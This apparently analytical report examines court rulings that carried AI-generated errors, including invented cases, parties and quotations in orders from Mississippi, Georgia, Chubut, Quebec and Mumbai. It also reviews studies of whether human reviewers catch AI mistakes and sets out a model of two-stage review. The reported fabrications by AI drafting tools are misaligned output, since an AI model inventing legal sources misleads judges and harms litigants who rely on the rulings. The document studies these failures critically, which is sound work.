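Wingate's order was worse, and the appeals court's October 2026 ruling on it casts doubt on whether a bypassed review fully explains the errors. On 20 July 2025, Wingate's court issued a temporary restraining order blocking a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges.

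Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes the errors the appeals court found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It claimed, without evidence, that three colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that don't appear in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who don't appear in the record and may not exist.

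Wingate, whose law clerk had used Perplexity for the draft, gave the same explanation as Neals. The state, which had lost, found the errors within two days. Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version on 23 July.

The corrected version cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, an appeals court decision that does not exist. Robinson reports that the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month. The citation was still there when the appeal reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. Arrington (2026) writes in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the panel raised the citation at oral argument.

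A bypassed review can explain the errors in the first version, but it less easily explains the one in the second. Wingate attributed the errors partly to "the posting of a draft opinion instead of a final one". If a reviewed final version already existed, it presumably replaced the draft, and an invented case had got through the standard review, including the citation software. If there was no final version, chambers prepared the replacement in a hurry, perhaps by fixing the errors on the state's list without rechecking the rest. Either way, people at the court had been told that the order contained fabrications, had corrected it, and had missed one that a single database search would have found. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a documented failure of technical screening.

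There is also some doubt about the first version, which Arrington describes as an order that Wingate signed. If Wingate did sign it, he had at least a chance to notice 11 unfamiliar plaintiffs.

When the state asked the court to restore the original order to the docket, the court refused and called the errors "clerical". Wingate later explained that by "clerical" he had meant failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning, and that he removed the order so nobody would cite it. He also wrote that the docket showed an accurate chronology. The appeals court disagreed. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the lower court had backdated the replacement order and given no explanation, and that the panel was "lucky" the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

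On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction that had followed the restraining order and sent the case to a different judge. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including misreadings of Supreme Court precedent as well as the fabrications. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph stating the result. Partly because of errors they did not make, the teachers and students who sued have lost their protection, at least for now, and the state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

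Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge at the hearing asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations did not sway the decision. An appeals court can rarely answer that question. A dated note of Wingate's reasons from before the draft existed would help, but he described no such note.

### A Georgia divorce order that a lawyer had drafted

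In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia judge signed an order that relied on cases that do not exist, as Watkins (2025) wrote for the state's Court of Appeals. The order denied Nimat Shahid's request to reopen her divorce case after the divorce had been granted. She had argued that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publishing an announcement.

The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had drafted the order. According to *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, the order cited two fictitious cases and two others unrelated to Shahid's request. Watkins thought the fictitious cases were "possibly" AI hallucinations, but nobody has established that.

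The judge's signature was the only review on record, and it is not known how carefully the judge read the draft. The judge had an earlier chance to spot the invented cases. Freed (2025), a lawyer who wrote about the case, explains that the husband's side had cited fictitious cases in its papers opposing the request, and the court carried two of them into its order.

The fake cases came to light only when Shahid appealed. The husband's lawyer, Lynch, then cited more fake cases in the appeal, some to support a claim for legal fees. The Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined Lynch $2,500.

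The two irrelevant cases are better evidence about substantive review than the two invented ones, because a busy judge might reasonably trust that a lawyer's citations exist. Anyone who opened the irrelevant cases would have seen that they didn't support the ruling, so it seems likely that the judge read none of the four.

The same thing may have happened again in Georgia. In May 2026, the state's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The order cited two invented cases and misrepresented two others. A public database of such incidents attributes these errors to both the prosecutor and the judge, which suggests that the judge adopted the prosecutor's text. In July, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued a standing order on AI and certifying citations (Emadi, 2026). It covers the orders lawyers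 draft for the court as well as their briefs. A certificate lets the judge hold a lawyer responsible, but it doesn't replace looking up the cases, since a lawyer can sign it without having checked them.

### A chatbot's message in an Argentine conviction

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbing a flat. The main evidence was footage from cameras near the flat and an expert's comparison of the images with the defendant, his clothes and his car. The defence argued that both were invalid. A line just above the section of the judgment that rejected this argument translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

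The judge had evidently copied a chatbot's reply into the judgment and signed it without removing the chatbot's introduction. Only he reviewed the judgment before its release. Neither the tool nor his instructions to it are known, so he may have asked it to decide the point or only to tidy his prose. The word "re-edited" suggests that some text already existed, but that text could have been the chatbot's own earlier draft.

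Neither side mentioned the line in the appeal. The defence challenged the evidence and the sentence, and the prosecution defended them. The three appeal judges noticed the line when they read the section to see how the judge had dealt with the evidence. In Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía acknowledged that without that line the judges would never have discovered the use of AI.

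Estefanía also noticed a more substantive problem. The section ended by declaring the evidence valid for an assessment that the judge "developed in the following pages". It read as if he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could use it. The section also named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had given their details to the tool. The province's rules on AI require human supervision and protection of personal data, and the panel concluded that supervision had been absent or deficient. It annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that the judge, Carlos Rogelio Richeri, would be investigated.

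That annulment no longer stands, although people still cite it. The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that a ruling is void only if a fault has substantially harmed a constitutional guarantee or caused the parties concrete harm, so breaking the AI rules is not enough. It added that appeals courts should examine the reasons a judge gives, and that the materials a judge used to reach them belong to secret deliberation. A new panel must now decide the defendant's original complaints about the evidence.

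The high court had a fair point, because the first panel had not shown that the section reached the wrong answer. But the high court's test makes AI delegation very hard to challenge, because the defendant would have to prove harm from a process he isn't allowed to see. The court also insists that a judge's control over AI must be "real, critical" and come before the ruling, but a judge who deletes the chatbot's opening line leaves no evidence that this control was missing.

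### Quebec and India

In the clearest case from Quebec, an arbitrator rejected a clinic's claim for millions of dollars from a public health body, and the award cited court decisions and other legal sources that don't exist. The public database lists four invented cases and one invented legal commentary. The clinic showed the province's Superior Court that these sources were invented, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). It is unknown what checks the award went through before its release.

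In April 2026, the court set the award aside because the arbitrator had used AI to draft it. The judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision. The legal blog Administrative Law Matters points out that the court accepted that clerks and colleagues may help draft reasons, but objected to the arbitrator handing over their own function.

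A month earlier, the newspaper La Presse had reported similar allegations against a Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case worth more than $120 million. The losing defendants allege in their appeal that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes this as the first allegation that problematic AI content reached a Canadian court decision. The case remains a suspected one, because nobody has definitively established whether AI was responsible, according to another National Magazine article. How the judge's office prepared and checked the text is not public either.

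The Indian example is also unresolved. The Mumbai bench of India's company law tribunal admitted Essel Infraprojects to insolvency proceedings in an order that cited several Supreme Court judgments. A suspended director of the company told the Supreme Court that all but two of the judgments, and the passages quoted from them, could not be verified. In May 2026, the Supreme Court treated the matter as a question of integrity and ordered an affidavit listing the disputed citations. The tribunal's benches normally have two members. If two people signed this order, requiring a second signature did not prevent the problem, perhaps because each assumed that the other, or the staff, had looked up the cases.

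### How many faulty rulings are on record

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, compiles the public database from court decisions around the world about AI hallucinations. Nearly all the entries concern lawyers, or people representing themselves, who filed invented material. A decision normally qualifies only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content, though Charlotin also includes some rulings in which AI use is only alleged.

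On 8 May 2026, the database contained 1,398 cases. The 50 most recent dated from 22 April to 6 May. Two of them, *Payne* and the Mumbai order, were listed with a judge or tribunal as a source of the error, and one, the Quebec award, was listed with an arbitrator. Of these three errors, only the arbitrator's has been confirmed by a court and had a decision-maker as its sole source.

No exact count of judges' errors is available for the whole database, but a tally of the American entries indicates the scale. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the 2,184 entries then in the database, of which 1,492 were American. Only about 20 of the American entries named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those named experts and prosecutors as well as judges. The tally counts any entry that names both a lawyer and a judge as a lawyer's error,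 so it may omit a few judges. The number of American rulings in which the judge was a source of errors is probably in the tens, which would fit the May sample, where one of 46 American entries named a judge.

The whole database grew by 56% in those five months. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, but judges and lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, and more people now report them to Charlotin.

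Robert Conrad, the director of the federal courts' administrative office, told Senator Grassley that the office knew of AI incidents only anecdotally and did not track them nationally. He was referring to the integrity of court filings, but the Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* takes this to mean that there are no statistics on withdrawn opinions either.

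### Who notices, and what gives the error away

| Ruling | Who noticed | What gave it away | Review before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion | Losing side | False quotations and misstated outcomes | Bypassed, according to the judge |
| Wingate's first order | Losing side | Parties, witnesses and phrases that were not in the case or the law | Bypassed, according to the judge |
| Wingate's corrected order | A news site, then the appeals court | One invented case | Unclear, but the correction missed it |
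| *Shahid* | Came to light on appeal | Two invented cases | A judge signed a lawyer's draft |
| Chubut conviction | Appeal judges | A chatbot's message | The judge signed it, and the first appeal panel found his supervision absent or deficient |
| Quebec award | Losing side | Invented cases and commentary | Unknown |
| Quebec fraud judgment | Losing side (alleged) | Supreme Court cases that may not exist | Unknown |
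| Mumbai tribunal order | A director contesting it (alleged) | Judgments nobody could verify | Unknown |

The losing side finds most of these errors, as the father's lawyers did in *FJL v TGO*, because it has a reason to look for mistakes that the winner would rather leave alone. Many losing parties could also afford good lawyers. CorMedix had a large law firm, Mississippi has an attorney general's office, and the Quebec defendants had $120 million at stake. Someone who loses a small claim without a lawyer may not know how to look up a citation, and is even less likely to suspect that a judge invented one.

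The Volokh Conspiracy advises people to check any ruling against them for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal. This is good advice, but it moves the technical screening from the court to the losing party, after the ruling has taken effect. Someone who has already lost a home or a job may not get it back even if the court withdraws the order.

A reader can prove most of the errors that exposed the problems in these rulings within minutes. A case is missing from the database, a quotation isn't in the opinion, or a plaintiff never sued. The misstated outcomes in Neals's opinion and the irrelevant cases in *Shahid* took more reading to find, but both rulings also contained fabrications. A lawyer who has found one invented quotation has an obvious reason to check everything else.

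None of these courts set aside a ruling because an AI draft with only genuine citations had applied the wrong legal test or ignored an argument. The Fifth Circuit came closest when it criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. Smith could only suggest that the misreading might be the work of the court's "AI agent", since mistakes like these look the same whether a person or a machine makes them.

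If Ana Ruiz's judge had signed the draft after the law clerk corrected it, the ruling would not have entered Charlotin's database, even if an appeals court had later reversed the ruling.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

The failure rate for AI-assisted rulings is unknown because neither the number of faulty rulings nor the total number of AI-assisted rulings is known. Suppose 20 American rulings are known to contain a judge's AI errors. The rate would be 1% if judges had issued 2,000 AI-assisted rulings, but 0.01% if they had issued 200,000. The Northwestern survey can't show which total is closer, because it counted judges rather than rulings.

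The figure of 20 would also be too low by an unknown amount. A judge who corrects a bad citation after a phone call from a lawyer may leave nothing for a database to record. Wingate's original order would have been much harder to study if the state had not kept a copy. But some suspected cases may not involve AI, since people also misquote cases and copy citations they haven't read.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If courts adopt good citation checkers, fewer rulings should cite invented cases, and the count should fall. The drop would reflect better technical screening, but the judges' own review could have stayed the same or got worse.

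The incidents are better evidence of how courts fail than of how often they do. There is no public proof that, in any of them, an AI error got through after staff completed the technical screening and a judge then read the draft against the record. Neals and Wingate described drafts that had not gone through the process, the Georgia judge relied on a lawyer's text, and the Chubut judge overlooked a stray sentence in his own judgment. These cases therefore don't show whether a careful judge would catch what a careful clerk missed.

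## Experiments and audits on whether reviewers catch errors

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are. Nobody appears to have run a test like this with judges and AI-drafted rulings. In the closest study, Worledge and colleagues audited default judgments that the Los Angeles County Superior Court had granted without AI, then tested whether law students reviewed such cases better with the Default Assistant.

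### Defects in judgments granted without AI

The audit covered 188 cases, filed in 2023 and 2024, in which a company that buys old debts had won a default judgment. A practising lawyer trained law students to check each file against written guidelines, which the court's judges and research attorneys had helped to develop. Three students assessed each case separately, and the majority answer counted. They found that:

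- 4% of the judgments had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late
- 10% should have been for a smaller amount, because the request for judgment didn't match the complaint
- 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before it won

The first figure rests on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be 2% or 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers, so the rate may well differ for other requests. If 4% did hold for all of the 30,000 requests the court may receive in a year, about 1,200 people would owe money under judgments the court should have refused.

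The court might dispute some of the findings, because the guidelines reflect what it required in September 2025 and staff may have read some requirements more loosely when they handled these cases. The student auditors also disagreed with each other on 12% of their answers about the last payment date, so the researchers added a third opinion.

The number of bad requests the court stopped is a better measure of its review. The researchers picked 92 of the cases from requests for judgment, rather than from judgments already granted. Six of the 92 had a major defect, and the court rejected none of the six on any ground the audit covered.

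The working conditions help explain this. A research attorney who has four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements can spend less than 20 seconds on each, while the student auditors took about 14 minutes per case. The losing party exposed most of the errors in published rulings, but defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is seldom an opposing party to point out errors.

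For high-volume work like this, the realistic comparison for AI-assisted review is a review that stopped none of six fatally flawed cases. People who worry about AI-assisted review often compare it instead with a judge who reads everything.

### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues then randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the Default Assistant. After 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court had helped to design, the two groups worked in separate rooms, with up to ten minutes for each case. Both groups had the case files and a checklist of the seven legal requirements, and marked each requirement as satisfied or not. The group with the assistant also saw its recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

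Each group produced 204 evaluations. With the tool, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%. This implies that the time for the whole checklist fell from nearly six minutes to a little over four, close to what the court's attorneys spend.

Accuracy combines two skills, catching defects and passing sound cases. The table shows them separately for the five requirements on which the sample contained any defects. The counts were calculated from the researchers' published rates, and the false-alarm counts are approximate.

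| Requirement | Defects | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) | 25 | 9 |
| Amounts claimed | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) | 26 | 9 |
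| Record of each sale of the debt | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 22 | 11 |
| **All five** | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) | 128 | 70 |

The students who used the tool found eight more defects, six of which concerned the amounts claimed. On the other four requirements together, the detection rate rose only from 79% to 82%. False alarms fell by nearly half, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer objections to sound cases. That makes sense, because a student who can't find an address in 55 pages may conclude that it is missing, and the tool shows her where it is. Fewer false alarms save time, but they don't help a defendant whose case has a real defect.

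The biggest gain was in comparing two documents. The company may not request more in its application for judgment than it asked for in its complaint. Unaided students missed seven of the 18 cases in which the company had requested more, and aided students missed one. Unaided students caught 13 defects in the debtor's address and aided students caught 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

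All these numbers are small, and more than one student reviewed some of the cases, so there are fewer separate cases than the numbers suggest. Worledge and colleagues warn against drawing much from them. They describe the change on the amounts claimed as a difference of one or two cases, which is hard to reconcile with the rates they report.

Of the requirements on this list, the record of sales most resembles a judge's work, because the reviewer has to reason about whether a series of documents proves ownership. Students caught three of the six defects with the tool and three without it. Six defects are too few to draw a conclusion from, but there is no sign here that the tool helped students find errors that took more thought.

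Eleven of the evaluations concerned a case with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of these and aided students nine. The court stopped none of six such cases, a much larger difference than the one between the two groups of students. The students had more time, fresh training and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. These advantages may have mattered more than the AI. They also had a drawback, since unaided students wrongly rejected 18% of the cases with no such defect.

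### Measuring over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at every point on which the tool's recommendation was wrong. They compared how often the aided students overruled it with how often the unaided students, who had never seen the recommendation, got the same points right.

Suppose the tool is wrong about 20 addresses. If unaided students get 16 of them right and aided students get 13, the tool has probably misled the aided students on three. The aided students got four more wrong, but unaided students made that many errors without the tool.

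The tool's published accuracy implies that roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations in the trial were wrong. Students who used the tool corrected most of these errors, but students working without it generally got more of the same cases right. The difference was only a few cases per requirement, but it appeared across the requirements. The researchers concluded that over-reliance is difficult to eliminate.

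The study also made the reverse comparison, on points where the tool was right and unaided students were wrong. These gains outweighed the losses, so overall accuracy rose. A court could reasonably accept this trade for bulk debt cases. People whose cases a reviewer got wrong with the tool but would have got right without it might disagree.

The students did more than copy the tool's answers. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, although the differences could be due to chance. On the seventh, the amounts claimed, the tool scored 93% and the students who used it 91%, so a few students evidently rejected correct answers from the tool.

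The published count combines two kinds of wrong recommendation that a court would want to count separately. A false warning sends the reviewer back to the file, where she will often find that nothing is wrong. A false "Satisfied" gives her a reason to stop checking, which can let a bad judgment through. This second error is also closer to the situation with an AI draft, which contains no warnings about its own mistakes.

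### From checklist answers to written reasons

The trial differed from real court work in ways that could have made its results better or worse. The students were new to debt cases, whereas court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of them. An experienced attorney should be quicker to notice that a date looks wrong, but she may also have learned that the tool is usually right and stopped opening its quotations. The students' ten-minute limit was also more than twice the time the court's attorneys spend. With less time, reviewers might get more help from the tool, or they might simply accept more of its answers.

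The whole session, including training, lasted four hours, which is too short for anyone to form habits. Automation bias is most likely after a long run of good recommendations, and none of these students had seen one. The researchers acknowledge that weeks or months of use could lead people to trust the tool too much or too little. Their planned year-long study with the court should be able to measure this.

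The largest difference is in what the students reviewed. They answered set questions, and the tool gave a verdict, a short explanation and a quotation for each one. A judge with an AI draft gets pages of continuous reasoning and no list of questions. To find the worst error in the Ruiz draft, the judge has to ask whether a worker needs proof at that stage of a case, and nothing in the draft prompts her to ask. The Los Angeles trial did not test that kind of error.

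In earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues cite, free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while evidence that people could check for themselves tended to reduce over-reliance. A draft ruling is a long explanation with citations attached, so a judge who reads the explanation and skips the citations would presumably be more likely to accept a wrong draft.

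Studies of other AI-written legal text mostly measure speed. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students analyse legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages, the students finished about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference, and students who got both were slower than those who got only the highlighting. As in the Los Angeles result, the useful help pointed people to the original document. But the study had no planted errors, and a one-sentence summary has much less room for misleading statements than a ruling.

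Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries for correctness. With one kind of highlighting, the average time per document fell from 148 seconds to 83, and the reviewers expressed more trust in the summaries. Neither result measures how many errors the reviewers caught, and a reviewer who had stopped looking closely would also be faster and more trusting.

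### Teachers who corrected wrong marks

A larger experiment did use planted errors, though the reviewers were teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a mistake less thoroughly when they believe a machine made it.

Each of 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed one student exercise that already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was either too harsh, because the student had answered four of five parts correctly and deserved an 8, or too lenient, because the student had answered only one correctly and deserved a 2. The exercise came with a list of which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and told others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

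When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from AI about 1.6 points. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, teachers ended up nearly two points from the fair mark under either label, with no reliable difference.

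The label had a modest effect. The more striking result is that teachers left so much of a three-point error in place, whoever had made it, even with the correct answers in front of them. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the suggested mark, which is probably part of the explanation. But no group marked the exercise without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from teachers' own ideas about fairness. Some teachers wrote that they take illness or a difficult home life into account, which could explain a few of the generous marks.

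The label effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and was small or absent among the others. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these comparisons are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that a court can solve the problem by assigning the review to its most computer-literate judge.

The researchers' explanation is less convincing than their main result. They calculate that teachers' views of the AI's ability account for about 73% of the label effect, and infer that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after seeing and correcting the mark, so the ratings may partly be attempts to justify what they had already decided.

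The experiment is most relevant to judges when they review numbers that they can partly correct, such as a prison sentence or an award of damages. If an AI draft proposes 30 months for a theft that deserves 12, a judge who lowers it to 20 may feel that she has corrected it. Judges usually either grant or deny a motion, which leaves less room for a partial correction. Judges must also give reasons and know that someone may appeal, whereas the teachers' only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity.

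In another respect the teachers had the easier job, because they could find the right answer by counting, while a judge has to work it out from the file and the law. Judges still need to be told when AI wrote a draft, but the label alone may not make them more careful. It seems to have made the teachers less careful when the errors were harsh.

### Sitting judges in Pakistan

The one large field experiment on generative AI with sitting judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judicial academy to enrol 1,559 trial judges, about half of the total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They then randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

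- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it
- 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 got only the general course

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments. Judges practised research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly checked the chatbot's output against its sources. Those who took this course each sent about 212 more prompts than judges who had no access, compared with about 25 more for those who took the general course.

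Districts with more of the trained judges also closed more cases. In a district where about one judge in five was trained, a typical share, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell very slightly. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the extra output did not appear to lower quality.

That conclusion is weaker than the one about output. The appeal figures cover only roughly the first nine months after the first judges' training, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear. Many errors also never lead to an appeal.

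The researchers also measured quality using the judges' written opinions. They had a GPT model compare pairs of opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, without labels showing which came first. The model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the targeted training, compared with 42% for judges without the tool. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared a sample of the same pairs and agreed with the model 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

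But the two opinions in each pair came from different cases, and nobody knew the right result in either. Comparing finished texts can reward clear reasoning, but it can't easily reveal that a judge overlooked a document in the file. The Ruiz draft might have done well in such a comparison because its paragraph about the lack of proof was clearly written. The judges also submitted the opinions as part of their coursework, so they may have chosen ones they were proud of.

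The study therefore doesn't measure whether judges caught the chatbot's mistakes, but its chat logs record what they asked for. Nearly 60% of prompts sought information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the point and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance.

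That last fifth of prompts is the most direct evidence available that judges with a drafting tool sometimes ask it for the decision as well as the text. The share of cases could be quite different, and some judges may have been testing the tool or looking for a second opinion. Even so, the finding casts some doubt on officials' assurances that AI only assists.

Training seems to have helped. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course asked for more summaries and text improvements and fewer answers to open-ended legal questions, which are harder to verify. Judging by the logs, the course also seems to have made judges more likely to decide a point before having the chatbot carry out the decision. If a court wants its judges to decide before the AI drafts, nine hours of lectures may work better than stating the rule in a policy.

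### Judges and risk scores

Researchers have studied judges and risk scores for much longer. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, using details such as age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on sentencing and release before trial. Judges often override them.

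Nielsen and colleagues summarise two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, early results indicated that the score had little effect on judges' decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, it led to more lenient conditions for some defendants and harsher ones for others, but made no difference to reoffending. Virginia courts introduced a different score to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, but overall imprisonment did not fall. When judges departed from the score, they were more lenient towards young defendants and less lenient towards black defendants.

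This is good evidence that judges don't automatically do what a computer recommends, but it is weaker evidence about how they treat drafts. Ignoring a risk score takes no extra work, while a judge who disagrees with an AI draft has to rewrite it. If she has several other rulings due that day, she has a real reason to decide that the draft is good enough.

Frequent overrides also don't show that a judge is detecting errors, since a judge who rejected a third of scores at random would override often but catch mistakes only by luck. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse.

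Judges who say they never let AI decide a case may well be right, but they aren't in a good position to know. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) gave eight judges explanations of how a defendant's risk score would have changed if the facts had been different. Some were confused at first. A second group of four got more training and could explain what the explanations meant, but still didn't change their decisions. With eight judges, this is only suggestive. The study also cites earlier research in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them.

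### The missing experiment with flawed AI rulings

No published study appears to have given sitting judges or their clerks AI-drafted rulings with known errors and counted how many they caught. The central claim of two-stage review, that the judge will find errors the technical screening missed, therefore has no direct test.

A few exercises come close to testing whether reviewers catch errors. The examiners who marked AI-written judgments for Karp and colleagues found many serious faults, and one remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". But their task was to find faults, while a judge with a full docket hopes to sign the draft and may read it differently. Judge Rodriguez's comparison is also informative, but he was only one judge and already knew the answer.

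Most tests with planted errors have used software as the reviewer. *From Process to Evidence* points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and this is true of both main studies here. The Default Assistant used GPT-4.1 and JudgeGPT used the GPT-4 family. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the error rates of those tools are probably out of date. The findings about people may last longer, because readers still have limited time and still prefer to agree with a plausible text. If better models make fewer errors, reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to catch, because they will have less practice and more reason to trust the drafts.

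In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 adults from Spain decided whether defendants were guilty, with an incorrect AI assessment as support. Some saw the assessment first, while others had to record their own judgment before seeing it. The participants were laypeople, so the results don't show how judges would behave. The same method could be used with judges, whole case files and draft rulings to test how often judges catch errors and whether recording their own judgment first helps.

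Scoring judges would be harder than scoring laypeople or teachers. A fabricated citation is an error whoever reads the draft, but lawyers may disagree about whether a draft applied a legal test correctly. Judges' decisions are not a perfect standard of correctness either. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeated with GPT-5 an earlier experiment on judges, describes the original finding that the judges paid little attention to the law when they decided the test case. If a judge in a new experiment rejected a sound draft for reasons unrelated to the law, the researchers would have to count that as the judge's mistake. They would therefore need drafts with errors that most lawyers would recognise once shown them, such as the demand for proof in the Ruiz draft or a 30-day deadline where the law gives 60.

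## How two reviews combine and how a court can measure them

A court that doesn't know how many errors its judges miss can at least work out which numbers it needs. Let p be the share of AI drafts that contain an error. Technical screening finds a share d1 of those errors, and the judge then finds a share d2 of what is left. If staff and judge correct everything they find, the share of signed rulings that still contain an error is:

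p × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2)

If 10% of drafts contain an error, screening finds half of the errors, and the judge finds half of the rest, then 2.5% of the signed rulings are faulty.

The formula is easy to misuse, because d2 is the judge's detection rate on drafts that have already been screened. A court might test its judges on unscreened drafts, find that they catch half the errors, and use that figure for d2. The result will be too optimistic if the judges do worse on screened drafts.

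### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A court has 100 AI drafts with one error each. Sixty of the errors are technical, such as a fabricated citation, and 40 are substantive, such as the demand for proof in the Ruiz draft. A judge who reviews the drafts alone finds half the errors of each kind.

The court then adds screening, which finds 54 of the 60 technical errors (90%) and none of the substantive ones. The judge finds two of the six technical errors that remain. The result now depends on how many substantive errors the judge finds.

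| Arrangement | Technical errors left | Substantive errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Screening, then a judge who still finds 50% of substantive errors | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Screening, then a judge who trusts the checked draft and finds 30% | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Screening, then a judge who spends the saved time on the merits and finds 60% | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The trusting judge leaves fewer errors in total than the judge working alone, but eight more substantive ones. With these numbers, screening does more harm than good if the average substantive error is more than 3.25 times as harmful as the average technical one. That seems likely, because a substantive error such as a wrongful dismissal can change someone's life, while a technical error such as a wrong page number rarely does.

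A court that counted only the total would miss the problem, because even if the judge stopped finding substantive errors, 44 errors would remain, which is fewer than 50.

### Why a judge may find fewer errors after screening

The errors that remain after screening are harder to find on average. In the example, most errors in unscreened drafts are technical, but 40 of the 46 that reach the judge after screening are substantive.

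The errors that get past screening are also rarer. If the 100 faulty drafts came from a batch of 1,000, one draft in ten would reach the judge with an error without screening, and about one in 22 with it. At three cases a day, roughly the pace in Shenzhen, a judge with screening would receive a faulty draft about once every seven working days. It is hard to keep looking carefully for errors that turn up so rarely.

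A separate problem is that a judge who trusts the first review may miss an error she would have caught in an unchecked draft. The Los Angeles trial found some over-reliance among law students, but on a tool's recommendations rather than a colleague's check.

Screening could also have the opposite effect, as in the last row of the table. A judge who no longer has to check whether the cited cases exist can spend that time on what they decided. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI drafts, but several institutions have years of experience with extra reviews of human-written drafts.

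### The veterans' board whose extra review changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals against government decisions on disability compensation and other benefits. In 1998 it set up a quality review programme in which a team of its best attorneys examined a random 5% of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo suggesting a correction.

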